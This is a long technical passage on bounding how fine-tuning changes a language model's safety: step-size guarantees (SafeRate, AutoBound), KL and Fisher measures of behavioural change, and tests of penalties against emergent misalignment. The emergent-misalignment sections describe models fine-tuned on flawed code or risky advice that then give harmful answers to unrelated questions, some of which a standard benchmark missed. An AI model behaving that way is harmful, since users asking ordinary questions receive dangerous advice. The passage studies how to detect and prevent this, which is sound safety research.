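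A trust region limits one step, and its centre moves with the parameters. After a thousand accepted steps the model can be far from where it started, so the method doesn't establish premise 3, that training stays inside the region. (Reinforcement learning uses trust regions that limit the change in a policy's behaviour instead of the distance moved.)

### Cubic regularization and the second-order guarantee

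Cubic regularization replaces the ball with a penalty on long steps. It minimises

f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·d + ½dᵀHd + (M/6)‖d‖³

If the Hessian changes by at most L_H times the distance moved, this expression is never below the true loss when M ≥ L_H. The method is therefore safe in the same way as gradient descent with η = 1/L, but it also uses curvature. At the saddle above, M = 6 is large enough as long as |y| stays below 1. The expression is lowest at y = ±⅓, where it equals 0.231 and the true loss is 0.198. When L_H is unknown, adaptive versions find a workable M by trying values and checking whether they work.

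Because these methods look at curvature, they can guarantee more than a small gradient. For small tolerances ε_g and ε_H, they reach a point where

‖∇f(θ)‖ ≤ ε_g and every eigenvalue of H is at least −ε_H

This second-order guarantee rules out saddles like (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but one eigenvalue of the Hessian is −1. Poor local minima satisfy both conditions, so the guarantee doesn't rule them out.

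*Beyond Nonconvexity* (2023) notes that early trust-region theory proved only that the iterates eventually approach such points, while later work bounds the number of iterations. According to Curtis and colleagues, a standard trust-region method can need on the order of 1/ε² iterations just to bring the gradient below ε, which is no better than plain gradient descent in the worst case. Cubic regularization needs on the order of 1/ε^1.5 iterations to bring the gradient below ε and every Hessian eigenvalue above −√ε. For ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, that is a million iterations instead of a hundred million. *An Inexact Regularized Newton Framework with a Worst-Case Iteration Complexity* (2017) describes this rate as optimal for a broad class of second-order methods, and Curtis and colleagues modify the trust-region method to match it.

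The proofs assume conditions that fine-tuning rarely meets. *A Newton-MR algorithm with complexity guarantees for nonconvex smooth unconstrained optimization* (2022) points out that the original cubic result assumes that a single L_H holds everywhere and that every step exactly minimises the cubic expression. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Curtis and colleagues avoid storing it by using only its products with vectors, but they still assume exact losses and gradients.

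### Majorization–minimization

Trial and check always needs a trial. An upper bound computed in advance makes the trial unnecessary, and majorization–minimization is the general method for using one. At each step t, it builds a majorizer M_t at the current parameters θ_t and moves to the point θ_{t+1} that minimises M_t. The loss cannot rise, because

f(θ_{t+1}) ≤ M_t(θ_{t+1}) ≤ M_t(θ_t) = f(θ_t)

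The first step holds because a majorizer is never below the loss, the second because θ_{t+1} minimises M_t, and the last because M_t equals the loss at θ_t. Gradient descent with η = 1/L and cubic regularization with M ≥ L_H are special cases.

Finding a majorizer is the hard part. Statisticians derived them by hand for logistic regression, support vector machines and other well-studied problems. *PRiSM* (2026), a method for adapting vision-language models to a few labelled examples, still does this. It derives a quadratic majorizer for the prototypes, the vectors that represent each class, and reports that the resulting steps are much larger than usual learning rates. It trains the encoder with ordinary gradient steps. For a whole deep network, *Automatic Optimisation of Normalised Neural Networks* (2023) says the main obstacle is finding a majorizer that one can derive and manipulate on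 paper.

### SafeRate

Streeter's SafeRate algorithm has a computer derive the majorizer. It relies on AutoBound, which Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, developed for bounding any function composed of known elementary operations. AutoBound's memory use grows with the number of inputs, so bounding the loss over billions of parameters is impractical. SafeRate avoids this by bounding the loss along a single line:

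1. Choose an update direction v, such as the negative gradient or the direction that Adam would take.
2. Restrict the loss to the line along v, which gives a function of one variable, h(η) = f(θ + ηv).
3. Use AutoBound to find a polynomial P with P(0) = h(0) and P(η) ≥ h(η) for every η between 0 and a cap η̄.
4. Move by the η in that interval that minimises P.
5. Double the cap η̄ for the next step if the chosen η was at least half of it. Otherwise halve it.

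The last step is meant to keep the interval from being too wide or too narrow. With a wide interval, AutoBound has to allow for more ways the loss could behave, so the bound is loose and the chosen update is small. Narrowing the interval tightens the bound, but the cap then limits the update.

Streeter and Dillon work through AutoBound's calculation for e^(x²) near x = 0.2. They want an upper bound that holds for x between −0.5 and 0.5, written in terms of z = x − 0.2, so z lies between −0.7 and 0.3. AutoBound breaks the function into its elementary parts and bounds each in turn. The inner part is exact:

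x² = 0.04 + 0.4z + z²

For u = x², which lies between 0 and 0.25, a known bound on the exponential function gives

e^u ≤ 1.0408 + 1.0408(u − 0.04) + 0.55883(u − 0.04)²

Substituting the first line into the second produces a polynomial with terms up to z⁴. To reduce it to a quadratic, AutoBound uses the fact that z³ is at most 0.3z² and z⁴ is at most 0.49z² on this interval. Collecting the terms gives

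e^(x²) ≤ 1.0408 + 0.41632z + 1.5382z²

The first two terms are the value and slope of the function at 0.2. The last term bounds the Taylor remainder, which is everything the value and slope leave out.

The gradient at x = 0.2 is 0.416, so the update direction is −0.416, and a cap of η̄ = 1.68 lets SafeRate move x as far as −0.5. The largest step would raise the loss from 1.041 to 1.284. SafeRate instead uses η = 0.325, where the quadratic bound is lowest. This moves x to 0.065, where the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1.013 and the actual loss is 1.004. Since 0.325 is less than half of 1.68, the cap drops to 0.84. Repeating the calculation from x = 0.065 with the smaller cap lowers the last coefficient from 1.54 to about 1.02. The new η is about 0.49, which moves x to about 0.001, near the minimum at 0. This η is more than half the cap, so the cap doubles.

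An older method derives such a bound from the largest second derivative on the interval. In this example it gives a coefficient of 1.93 instead of 1.54, so the first step would be a fifth shorter. The gap grows quickly with network depth. In Streeter's tests on networks with three hidden layers, the older method gave a learning rate 11 times smaller than AutoBound's, and with four layers it was 2,500 times smaller.

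SafeRate's guarantee needs no smoothness constant, but it is only a guarantee that the loss will not rise. If the bounds were very loose, the steps could be so short that the model barely learned. There is no complete theory of how tight AutoBound's bounds are, so Streeter proves a convergence rate for smooth losses by assuming that the algorithm is given the standard quadratic bound.

### Experiments and cost

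Streeter tested SafeRate on networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained to classify the first 1,000 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Every step used all 1,000 images. With one hidden layer, SafeRate using Adam's direction reached a lower training loss after 1,024 steps than any tuned optimizer in the comparison. With the plain gradient direction, it took about a tenth as many steps as tuned gradient descent to reach the same loss.

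Each SafeRate step needs an extra forward pass to compute the bound. In the one-layer test, a step took about 2.5 times as long as a step of Adam, so SafeRate did slightly worse than Adam for the same running time. A second algorithm, SafeCombination, bounds the loss over several directions at once, for example one per layer, each with its own step size. It made more progress per step, but each step took about 13 times as long as Adam's with one hidden layer and about 100 times as long with two.

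The bounds were tight enough to be useful. On the first training step of a network with one hidden layer, the quadratic bound almost equaled the loss. Deeper networks needed higher-degree polynomials, but a fourth-degree bound was still nearly tight at 64 layers.

In the post *AutoBound on neural network can achieve OOMs lower training loss*, a forum user asked whether the results were a huge advance that would carry over to language models. The experiments don't support that, since they measured training loss on a thousand small images. Google's notes on its AutoBound library list support for squared-error loss on fully connected and convolutional networks, with three activation functions. Language models also use attention and cross-entropy. The mathematics covers both, because they are built from elementary operations, but the notes don't list them as supported. The notes also recommend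 64-bit arithmetic for deeper networks, whereas developers often fine-tune language models in 16-bit.

Streeter mentions a related method, automatic gradient descent, that did train deep networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Bernstein and colleagues developed it independently in 2023. It reached this scale by using approximations that are not true upper bounds, so it lacks the guarantee that such bounds provide.

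### Bounding a safety loss

All of these guarantees concern the loss that the algorithm measured or bounded on the data it used. In the original two-parameter example, SafeRate would move to (3, 4) in one step and break the safety limit, just as gradient descent did.

AutoBound can also bound a safety loss, provided the loss is differentiable. Suppose S(θ) is the average of −ln p over 1,000 harmful prompts, where p is the probability that the model gives a stored refusal, and S must stay at or below a ceiling τ. At each step, AutoBound would produce a second polynomial Q that is never below S along the update line. The algorithm would then minimise P using only values of η for which Q(η) ≤ τ. Q(0) equals the current value of S, so if the starting model is at or below the ceiling, the algorithm can always choose η = 0 and leave the model unchanged, and every model the run produces will also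 be at or below the ceiling.

This would prove the safety property for those prompts without the constant K or a limit on distance, and it would take the direction of training into account. In the two-parameter example, the run would stop when the output for (1, 1) reached 5, at a training loss of 1.02, slightly lower than the 1.1 that the safe ball allowed. With targets of 4 and −4, the ceiling on S would block none of the harmless path, whereas the ball blocked the last third. SafeRate can only shorten a step, not change its direction, so the run would never reach the point (2, 3), which also meets the limit and has a lower training loss of 1.

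A developer could enforce the same ceiling by taking a step, measuring the model on the 1,000 prompts, and undoing the step if the score was too high. This check would need no special software and would work on actual refusals, which are not differentiable. Computing a bound before the step matters most when trying a bad step does harm, as it might for a robot learning in the real world. A language model that exists only briefly during fine-tuning and never answers a user does no such harm. However, the bound covers every point along the line, not just its end, which is a one-dimensional version of certifying a region of parameters.

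Neither method predicts how a whole run will go. SafeRate computes each bound from the current parameters, so errors do not build up, but the run may stall at the ceiling before the model has learned its task. A certificate issued before training would have to cover every parameter setting the run might reach. *FullCert* (2024) does this for training data that an attacker may have altered, but its set of possible parameters grows with every update. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) explains that errors in such bounds can build up until the bounds explode, even when training starts at a minimum. It gets tighter bounds by keeping the exact form of each update, which takes more computation.

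Small random batches cause a different problem, because an update can lower the loss on its own batch without lowering the average loss. Take one parameter x and two examples with losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². Their average is lowest at x = 0, where it is ½. Suppose training starts there and each batch contains one example, alternating between the two. SafeRate's bound is exact in this case, so the parameter jumps to 1, then to −1, then back to 1. After the first step, each update lowers its own batch's loss from 2 to 0, while the average loss stays at 1, twice its starting value. *Beyond automatic differentiation* (Streeter, 2023) therefore limits the guarantee to full-batch training.

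*GradRepair-ODE* (2026) gives a condition that would catch this, although it deals with numerical error, not random batches. An update direction is certain to point downhill only if the error in the gradient is smaller than the gradient. At x = 0, the first batch's gradient has size 1 and the true gradient is zero, so the error is also 1 and the update fails the condition. A developer who samples batches usually has no firm limit on the error. For a safety loss, the simplest remedy is to take the update direction from a batch but compute the bound on all 1,000 harmful prompts every time. With batches of 32 training examples, the bound then covers about 30 times as many examples as the batch.

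Even then, the ceiling applies to an average. If τ = 0.05, the 1,000 losses can add up to as much as 50. Each prompt on which the stored refusal has a probability below one half contributes at least 0.69, so there can be up to 72 such prompts, and the model might comply with any of them. A separate ceiling for each prompt would fix this, but no ceiling on these losses limits what the model does with a prompt outside the set, such as the same request in another language. The developer can estimate how often the model complies by testing it on fresh prompts, but must keep those prompts out of the step-size calculation, because training will tend to favour updates that pass on the prompts it uses.

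## Distance between parameters and change in behaviour

Checking a safety loss at every step works however far the parameters have moved. A limit on distance instead depends on premise 2, that the safety property changes by less than the margin within a region around the starting model. If the region is a ball, this requires that small displacements cause only small changes in behaviour, but in a neural network they sometimes cause large ones.

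### KL divergence

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Write p(y) for the original model's probability of response y, and q(y) for the updated model's. The KL divergence between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over all responses. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and an update lowers this to 85%. Counting only whether the model refuses, the divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.15), or about 0.051. Swapping the two models gives 0.070, so the order matters.

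A limit on KL divergence can establish premise 2 without the unknown constant K. Grouping responses into refusals and everything else never increases the divergence, and neither does averaging over prompts. So if a model starts at 95% refusals on a set of harmful prompts, and the average divergence on those prompts stays below 0.05, the model must refuse more than 85% of the time. This limit is tight because the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A 200-token response can average only about 0.00025 per token.

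### The Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix converts a small displacement into the KL divergence it causes. Write g(y) for the gradient of ln p(y) with respect to the parameters, and H(y) for its matrix of second derivatives. After a small displacement Δθ, the new log-probability is approximately

ln q(y) ≈ ln p(y) + g(y)·Δθ + ½ΔθᵀH(y)Δθ

The divergence is the average of ln p(y) − ln q(y) over the original model's responses, so

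KL(p‖q) ≈ −(average of g)·Δθ − ½Δθᵀ(average of H)Δθ

Both averages simplify because probabilities always add up to 1. Since g is ∇p/p, its average is Σ∇p(y), which is the gradient of a constant and therefore zero. H equals ∇²p/p − ggᵀ, and the average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason. What remains is the average of ggᵀ, which is the Fisher matrix F:

KL ≈ ½ΔθᵀFΔθ

With several prompts, F is the average of their Fisher matrices.

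The formula is accurate only for small displacements. Suppose a single parameter z sets the refusal probability to 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At a refusal probability of 95%, F is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Lowering z by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00024, which matches the formula. Reducing the probability to 85% requires lowering z by 1.21. For that change, the formula gives 0.035, but the true divergence is 0.051.

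With more than one parameter, the divergence depends on the direction of a displacement as well as its length. If F is the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 0.01, a displacement of length 0.1 along the first axis gives a divergence of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same displacement along the second axis gives 0.00005, which is ten thousand times smaller. A ball that keeps the divergence at or below 0.00005 in every direction can have a radius of at most 0.001, even though the parameters could move a hundred times further along the second axis without exceeding that limit.

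### Large displacements that change nothing

Moving the parameters a long way can also leave behaviour unchanged. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In the earlier two-layer network with a ReLU between its weights a and b, multiplying a by 10 and b by 1/10 therefore leaves the output the same for every input. Starting from (1, 1), this moves the parameters to (10, 0.1), a distance of about 9. In a larger network, scaling one ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and the next layer's weights by 1/10 also leaves the output the same.

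The parameter settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) produce the same behaviour. For a positive input, the output is ab times the input. Moving the parameters by up to 0.1 can change that output by about 15% when starting from (1, 1), but can double it or reduce it to zero when starting from (10, 0.1). A distance limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another that behaves identically.

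The Fisher formula adjusts for this when the displacement is small, but it fails over the long move between the two settings. If the input is 1 and the model adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to its output, the formula at (1, 1) gives a divergence of about 33, when the true divergence is zero.

### Better measures of distance

Natural gradient descent measures each step with F instead of Euclidean distance. For a given limit on ½dᵀFd, it takes the step d with the largest drop in loss predicted from the gradient. This step is a multiple of −F⁻¹∇f. Suppose F = diag(100, 0.01), the gradient is (1, 1) and the limit is 0.00005. An ordinary gradient step can move about 0.001 along each axis, for a predicted drop in loss of 0.002. The natural gradient step moves 0.1 along the second axis and almost nothing along the first, for a predicted drop of 0.1.

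F has as many entries as the Hessian, so practical methods approximate it. Keeping only the diagonal leaves one number per parameter but ignores how parameters act together. If 1,000 parameters push the output in the same direction, moving them together can change behaviour by 1,000 times what the diagonal predicts.

Limiting the divergence from each step also does not limit the divergence over the whole run. With F fixed, 100 steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.00005, produce a total divergence of 0.5, because divergence grows with the square of distance. Limits on policy change in reinforcement learning have the same problem.

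Per-layer spectral limits take less computation. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If a layer's weights change by ΔW, its output for an input x changes by at most the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of x. For example, two changes to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can both have Euclidean norm 1, but the spectral norm is 1 for a change concentrated in a single direction and about 0.03 for one spread evenly over all 1,000 directions. A Euclidean limit treats the two changes as equal, while a spectral limit allows the spread-out change to have a Euclidean norm about 32 times larger.

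The spectral bound covers the worst-case input to the layer, even if no prompt produces it, and later layers may amplify the change in the layer's output. Rescaling the weights also affects the bound. In the ReLU example, a change of 0.1 in b changes the output ten times as much at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

### Which measure predicts forgetting

Researchers have compared these measures mainly by how well they predict forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to the forgetting across many runs. R² is the share of the variation that the curve explains:

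| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other order | 0.93 |
| Euclidean distance weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The paper also compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and kept the model closer to the original in KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on answers chosen to make the divergence as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because changing the divergence changed the forgetting.

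On Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model from Alibaba, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues reported the weight measures only for the small network. They also left open why divergence measured on images of digits should predict forgetting on images of clothes.

Later results are more mixed. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of 0.52 across several models, methods and tasks, which explains only about a quarter of the variation. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, the KL divergence was 3.0 and accuracy on other tasks fell by 14 percentage points. The same method on instruction-following tasks gave a divergence of 25 but a fall of only 3 points. These accuracy figures average two safety datasets with tests of mathematics and general ability,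 so they don't isolate the effect on safety.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though it used only six runs for each combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link between divergence and forgetting in models trained with random perturbations, but none in models trained with a reinforcement learning method that already penalised divergence.

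Plain distance did even worse in *MixSD* (2026), which taught new facts to three Qwen3 models and compared about 40 checkpoints for each. The squared length of the displacement correlated with forgetting at 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. Dividing ΔθᵀFΔθ by that squared length measures how sensitive the model is to movement in that direction, regardless of how far the parameters moved. This ratio correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. However, the paper estimated a diagonal F from the same general benchmarks it used to measure forgetting, so using the ratio requires knowing in advance which abilities to protect.

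Models sometimes forget less when training moves their weights a shorter distance. In *RAFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method moved a 3-billion-parameter model's weights 12.6% less than standard training did and preserved more of the model's general ability. A single comparison between two methods can't show that the shorter distance caused this.

Penalising KL divergence can reduce forgetting, though a strong penalty hinders learning. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a penalty coefficient of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting but made the model somewhat worse at learning its new task. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model learned slightly better than without the penalty and still forgot much less.

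### The choice of prompts

Both KL divergence and F depend on the prompts used to measure them. Suppose F = diag(0.01, 100) on the training prompts and diag(100, 0.01) on harmful requests. Moving the parameters 0.1 along the first axis gives a KL divergence of about 0.00005 on the training prompts and 0.5 on the harmful requests. A penalty computed on the training data would barely discourage this move.

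*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* measures safety by the average log-probability of the intended responses. It proves that if the starting model matches the intended distribution exactly, the loss of safety after fine-tuning equals the KL divergence on the safety prompts. The relevant divergence is therefore the one on safety prompts, which may be quite different from the prompts in the fine-tuning data.

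Developers can measure the divergence on other text. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a small synthetic dataset with a penalty for divergence on 100 random sentences per update, drawn from Wikipedia and a collection of books. This protects general language ability, but these sentences rarely resemble harmful requests, so refusals could change with little effect on the penalty.

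A limit on average divergence, like the ceiling on an average safety loss, can hide failures on single prompts. If a model's refusal rate falls from 99% to 1% on one harmful prompt in 1,000 and nothing else changes, the average divergence in whether it refuses is only about 0.0045.

### Emergent misalignment

The choice of prompts matters especially when fine-tuning causes harm on topics outside the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Broad misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the example of a model that suggests self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question.

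Training very few parameters can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices, whose product is added to the weights in chosen layers. At rank 1, the product is a column times a row, so changing a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix takes 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. According to Kaczér and colleagues, earlier work had produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters in a few layers, in models as small as half a billion parameters.

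Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training a single rank-1 adapter for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Low rank restricts the direction of the change in weights but not its size, and they used a scaling factor of 256 to enlarge the adapter's contribution. A limit on the norm of the adapter's own matrices would therefore allow the model's weights to move further than the limit suggests.

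They also found that results depend on superficial features of the data. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were matched, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw little sign of misalignment on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because the model gave harmful answers mostly to innocent questions. A developer who defines the safety property as refusing harmful requests could therefore miss the problem.

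Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't appear to prevent emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They found no run that was clearly less misaligned at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They did not test a cap on how far the parameters could move from their starting values.

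A cap on how far parameters move may even favour the worse outcome, general misalignment, over misalignment only in the training domain. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as reported by Kaczér and colleagues, found that general misalignment takes a parameter change with a smaller norm and is also the more stable solution.

A limit on distance can allow a broad change in behaviour while ruling out a narrow one. Suppose a model has two parameters, g and c, which both start at 0. The harmfulness of its medical answers is g, and the harmfulness of all its other answers is g − c. Training on harmful medical advice pushes g to 1 and leaves c at 0, because c has no effect on medical answers. The model is then broadly harmful, at a distance of 1 from the start. A model that is harmful only on medical questions has g = c = 1, at a distance of about 1.41. Any ball around the start that contains this narrow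 solution therefore also contains the broad one, and a ball of radius 1.2 contains only the broad solution.

This is consistent with the m/K bound, since a small enough ball excludes both solutions. But a ball that small would also prevent the model from fully learning the training task, so premise 4 would fail.

### Testing penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested five interventions during training:

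- A penalty on KL divergence from the original model, measured on the training data.
- A feature-distance penalty on changes in the model's internal activations, measured at every fifth layer.
- Persona steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training so that the weights have less reason to move that way.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
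- Interleaving, which mixes in ordinary instruction data, here equal to 5% of the training set.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, using 5,400 examples in each domain. They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions, and a language model graded the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

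The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The four domain columns show the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions. The "In-domain" column shows the average percentage for questions from the training domains, which measures how well the model learned the harmful task. OpSwap is a harmless arithmetic task, and its column shows average accuracy on the three versions with unfamiliar rules.

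| Intervention | Code | Law | Medicine | Security | In-domain | OpSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| Persona steering | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
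| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Interleaving, random data | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Interleaving, selected data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.3 | 35.7 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by at least 90% in every domain. It also worked on the larger model, where the rate fell from 35.4% to 2.5% for medicine and from 40.8% to 5.8% for law. With LoRA, the penalty needs little extra memory, because switching off the adapter recovers the original model for comparison. Each result comes from a single run, and the team chose the penalty's strength after trying several values on the smaller model.

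The KL penalty also nearly halved in-domain misalignment, so part of its benefit came from preventing the model from learning the training task. It can also prevent the model from learning a harmless task, as results on OpSwap show. The easiest version of OpSwap involves simplifying ordinary algebraic expressions, and the model trained with the penalty did this as well as any other model. The harder versions swap the meanings of the arithmetic operators. On these, standard fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with the penalty scored between 0% and 1%, exactly as it had before fine-tuning.

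The KL penalty did better in a more realistic test, which used questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% after standard fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without the penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 lowered the final score to 88%, and a coefficient of 1 lowered it to 61%, below the score before training.

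The feature-distance penalty made almost no difference to misalignment or learning. Increasing its strength from 0.01 to 1 hardly changed the results. This suggests that the penalty was too weak to restrict training at any strength tested, so the experiment can't show whether a binding limit on feature distance would help.

Another of their tests helps separate the effect of KL divergence from the choice of prompts. They took random harmless prompts from the instruction dataset, had the original model answer them, and mixed these answers into the training data. On average, training a model to reproduce the original's answers lowers its KL divergence from the original on those prompts, so the method acts much like a KL penalty applied to general prompts instead of the harmful training data.

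For the 7-billion-parameter model, this kept general misalignment between 0.6% and 4.9%, and in-domain misalignment stayed at 36.6%, about the same as with fine-tuning alone. The simple model with g and c has the same pattern. A penalty on changes to medical answers lowers g, which makes all answers less harmful but also prevents the model from learning the task. A penalty on changes to the other answers raises c instead, so training can reach the narrow solution at g = c = 1.

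General prompts gave weaker protection in some cases. After medical training, the larger model still gave misaligned answers 11.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% with the KL penalty on the training data. Choosing the prompts more carefully can help. For the selected data in the table, Kaczér and colleagues removed refusals and used examples whose answers were much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model. Compared with random data, this lowered misalignment after medical training from 4.4% to 1.5% on the smaller model and from 11.3% to 7.9% on the larger one.

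## Limits on policy change in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions. An update that changes how the model acts also changes the situations it encounters, but the update was based on data from the old situations. Researchers therefore limit how much the policy can change in one update.

### Policy, return and advantage

The policy chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s). For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each action earns a reward. The return J(π) is the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The advantage A(s, a) is how much higher the return from state s is when the policy takes action a first and then follows π than when it follows π throughout. Policy-gradient methods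 move the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which makes actions with positive advantage more likely.

A step in that direction can still lower the return. Suppose a system decides each morning and each evening whether to give a patient a drug. No dose is worth 1, one dose is worth 2, and two doses are worth −10. The evening decision ignores the morning one, and a single parameter p sets the probability of a dose on each occasion. The return is

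J = 1 + 2p − 13p²

At p = 0, giving a dose on either occasion has an advantage of 1, so the gradient favours raising p. As p rises, the return peaks at p = 0.077, falls back to its initial value of 1 at p = 0.154, and reaches −10 at p = 1. The advantages are correct at p = 0, but each holds only if the system does not give the other dose.

The performance difference lemma explains the error. Under the lemma, as given in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024), the change in return equals the old policy's advantages averaged over the new policy's states and actions. At p = 1, the morning dose still has an advantage of 1, but the evening dose now follows another dose, so its advantage is −12. The sum, −11, is exactly the change in return.

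Liu, Li and Wei also prove that, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state, a standard form of policy gradient converges to the best return at any constant step size. Such a system could learn to withhold the evening dose only after a morning dose. Neural networks use the same parameters in every state, so a change that helps in one state can cause harm in another, as changing p does here.

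### Kakade and Langford's bound

In 2002, Kakade and Langford gave a lower bound on improvement that subtracts a penalty for policy change. Their new policy follows a candidate policy with probability α at each step, and otherwise follows the old one. Let G be the gain that the old policy's advantages predict for switching to the candidate completely, measured in the states the old policy visits. Let ε be the largest size of the candidate's average advantage in any state. Then

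J(π_new) − J(π_old) ≥ αG − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)²

The penalty comes from the change in states. The system's state can differ from the old policy's only if the system has followed the candidate at least once, and the chance of that after t steps is at most αt. In those cases the prediction for the next step is wrong by at most 2αε. Summing 2αε × αt × γᵗ over all t gives the penalty.

For small α the gain outweighs the penalty, because the gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α². But the α that maximizes the bound can be tiny. With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and G = 2, the bound is 2α − 180α². It is highest at α = 0.0056, where it guarantees a gain of 0.0056, and above α = 0.011 it guarantees no improvement. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the penalty coefficient from 180 to 19,800.

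### Safe policy gradients

Kakade and Langford's method mixes two policies. Papini and colleagues instead prove a guarantee for ordinary gradient steps by bounding the curvature of the return. The descent lemma then applies with its signs reversed, because training maximizes the return rather than minimizing a loss.

Their condition concerns ln π(a|s) as a function of the parameters. A class of policies is smoothing if three constants hold for every state and every parameter setting, averaging over the policy's actions:

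- The gradient of ln π has average length at most ψ.
- The squared length of that gradient averages at most κ.
- The Hessian of ln π has average spectral norm at most ξ.

If every reward lies between −R and R, the return is then L-smooth with

L = R/(1 − γ)² × (2γψ²/(1 − γ) + κ + ξ)

The κ and ξ terms account for changes in the action probabilities within a state. The ψ² term accounts for the effect of those changes on later states, which is why it has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). With exact gradients, the best step size is again η = 1/L.

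For example, a policy's action might be a weighted sum of fixed features plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the feature vector's length is at most 1, ψ is about 0.8/σ, and κ and ξ are both 1/σ². With σ = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, L is about 1,346 and the step size is 0.00074. Halving σ quadruples L, so a less random policy needs shorter steps. Keeping σ at 1 and raising γ to 0.99 increases L to about 1.3 million.

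A real system has to estimate the gradient from N episodes, so the estimate ĝ contains an error. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, this error is at most e/√N. Papini and colleagues choose the step size and batch size that give the most guaranteed improvement per episode:

η = 1/(2L) and N = 4e²/‖ĝ‖²

This batch is large enough to keep the error below half the length of ĝ, so the update still points uphill. The guaranteed gain is ‖ĝ‖²/(8L).

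In the example, e is about 141 with long episodes, δ = 0.05 and the better of the paper's two gradient estimators. If ĝ has length 1, one update needs 80,000 episodes and guarantees a gain in return of about 0.00009, on a scale from −10 to 10. The gradient shrinks near a maximum, and if ĝ has length 0.1, an update needs 8 million episodes.

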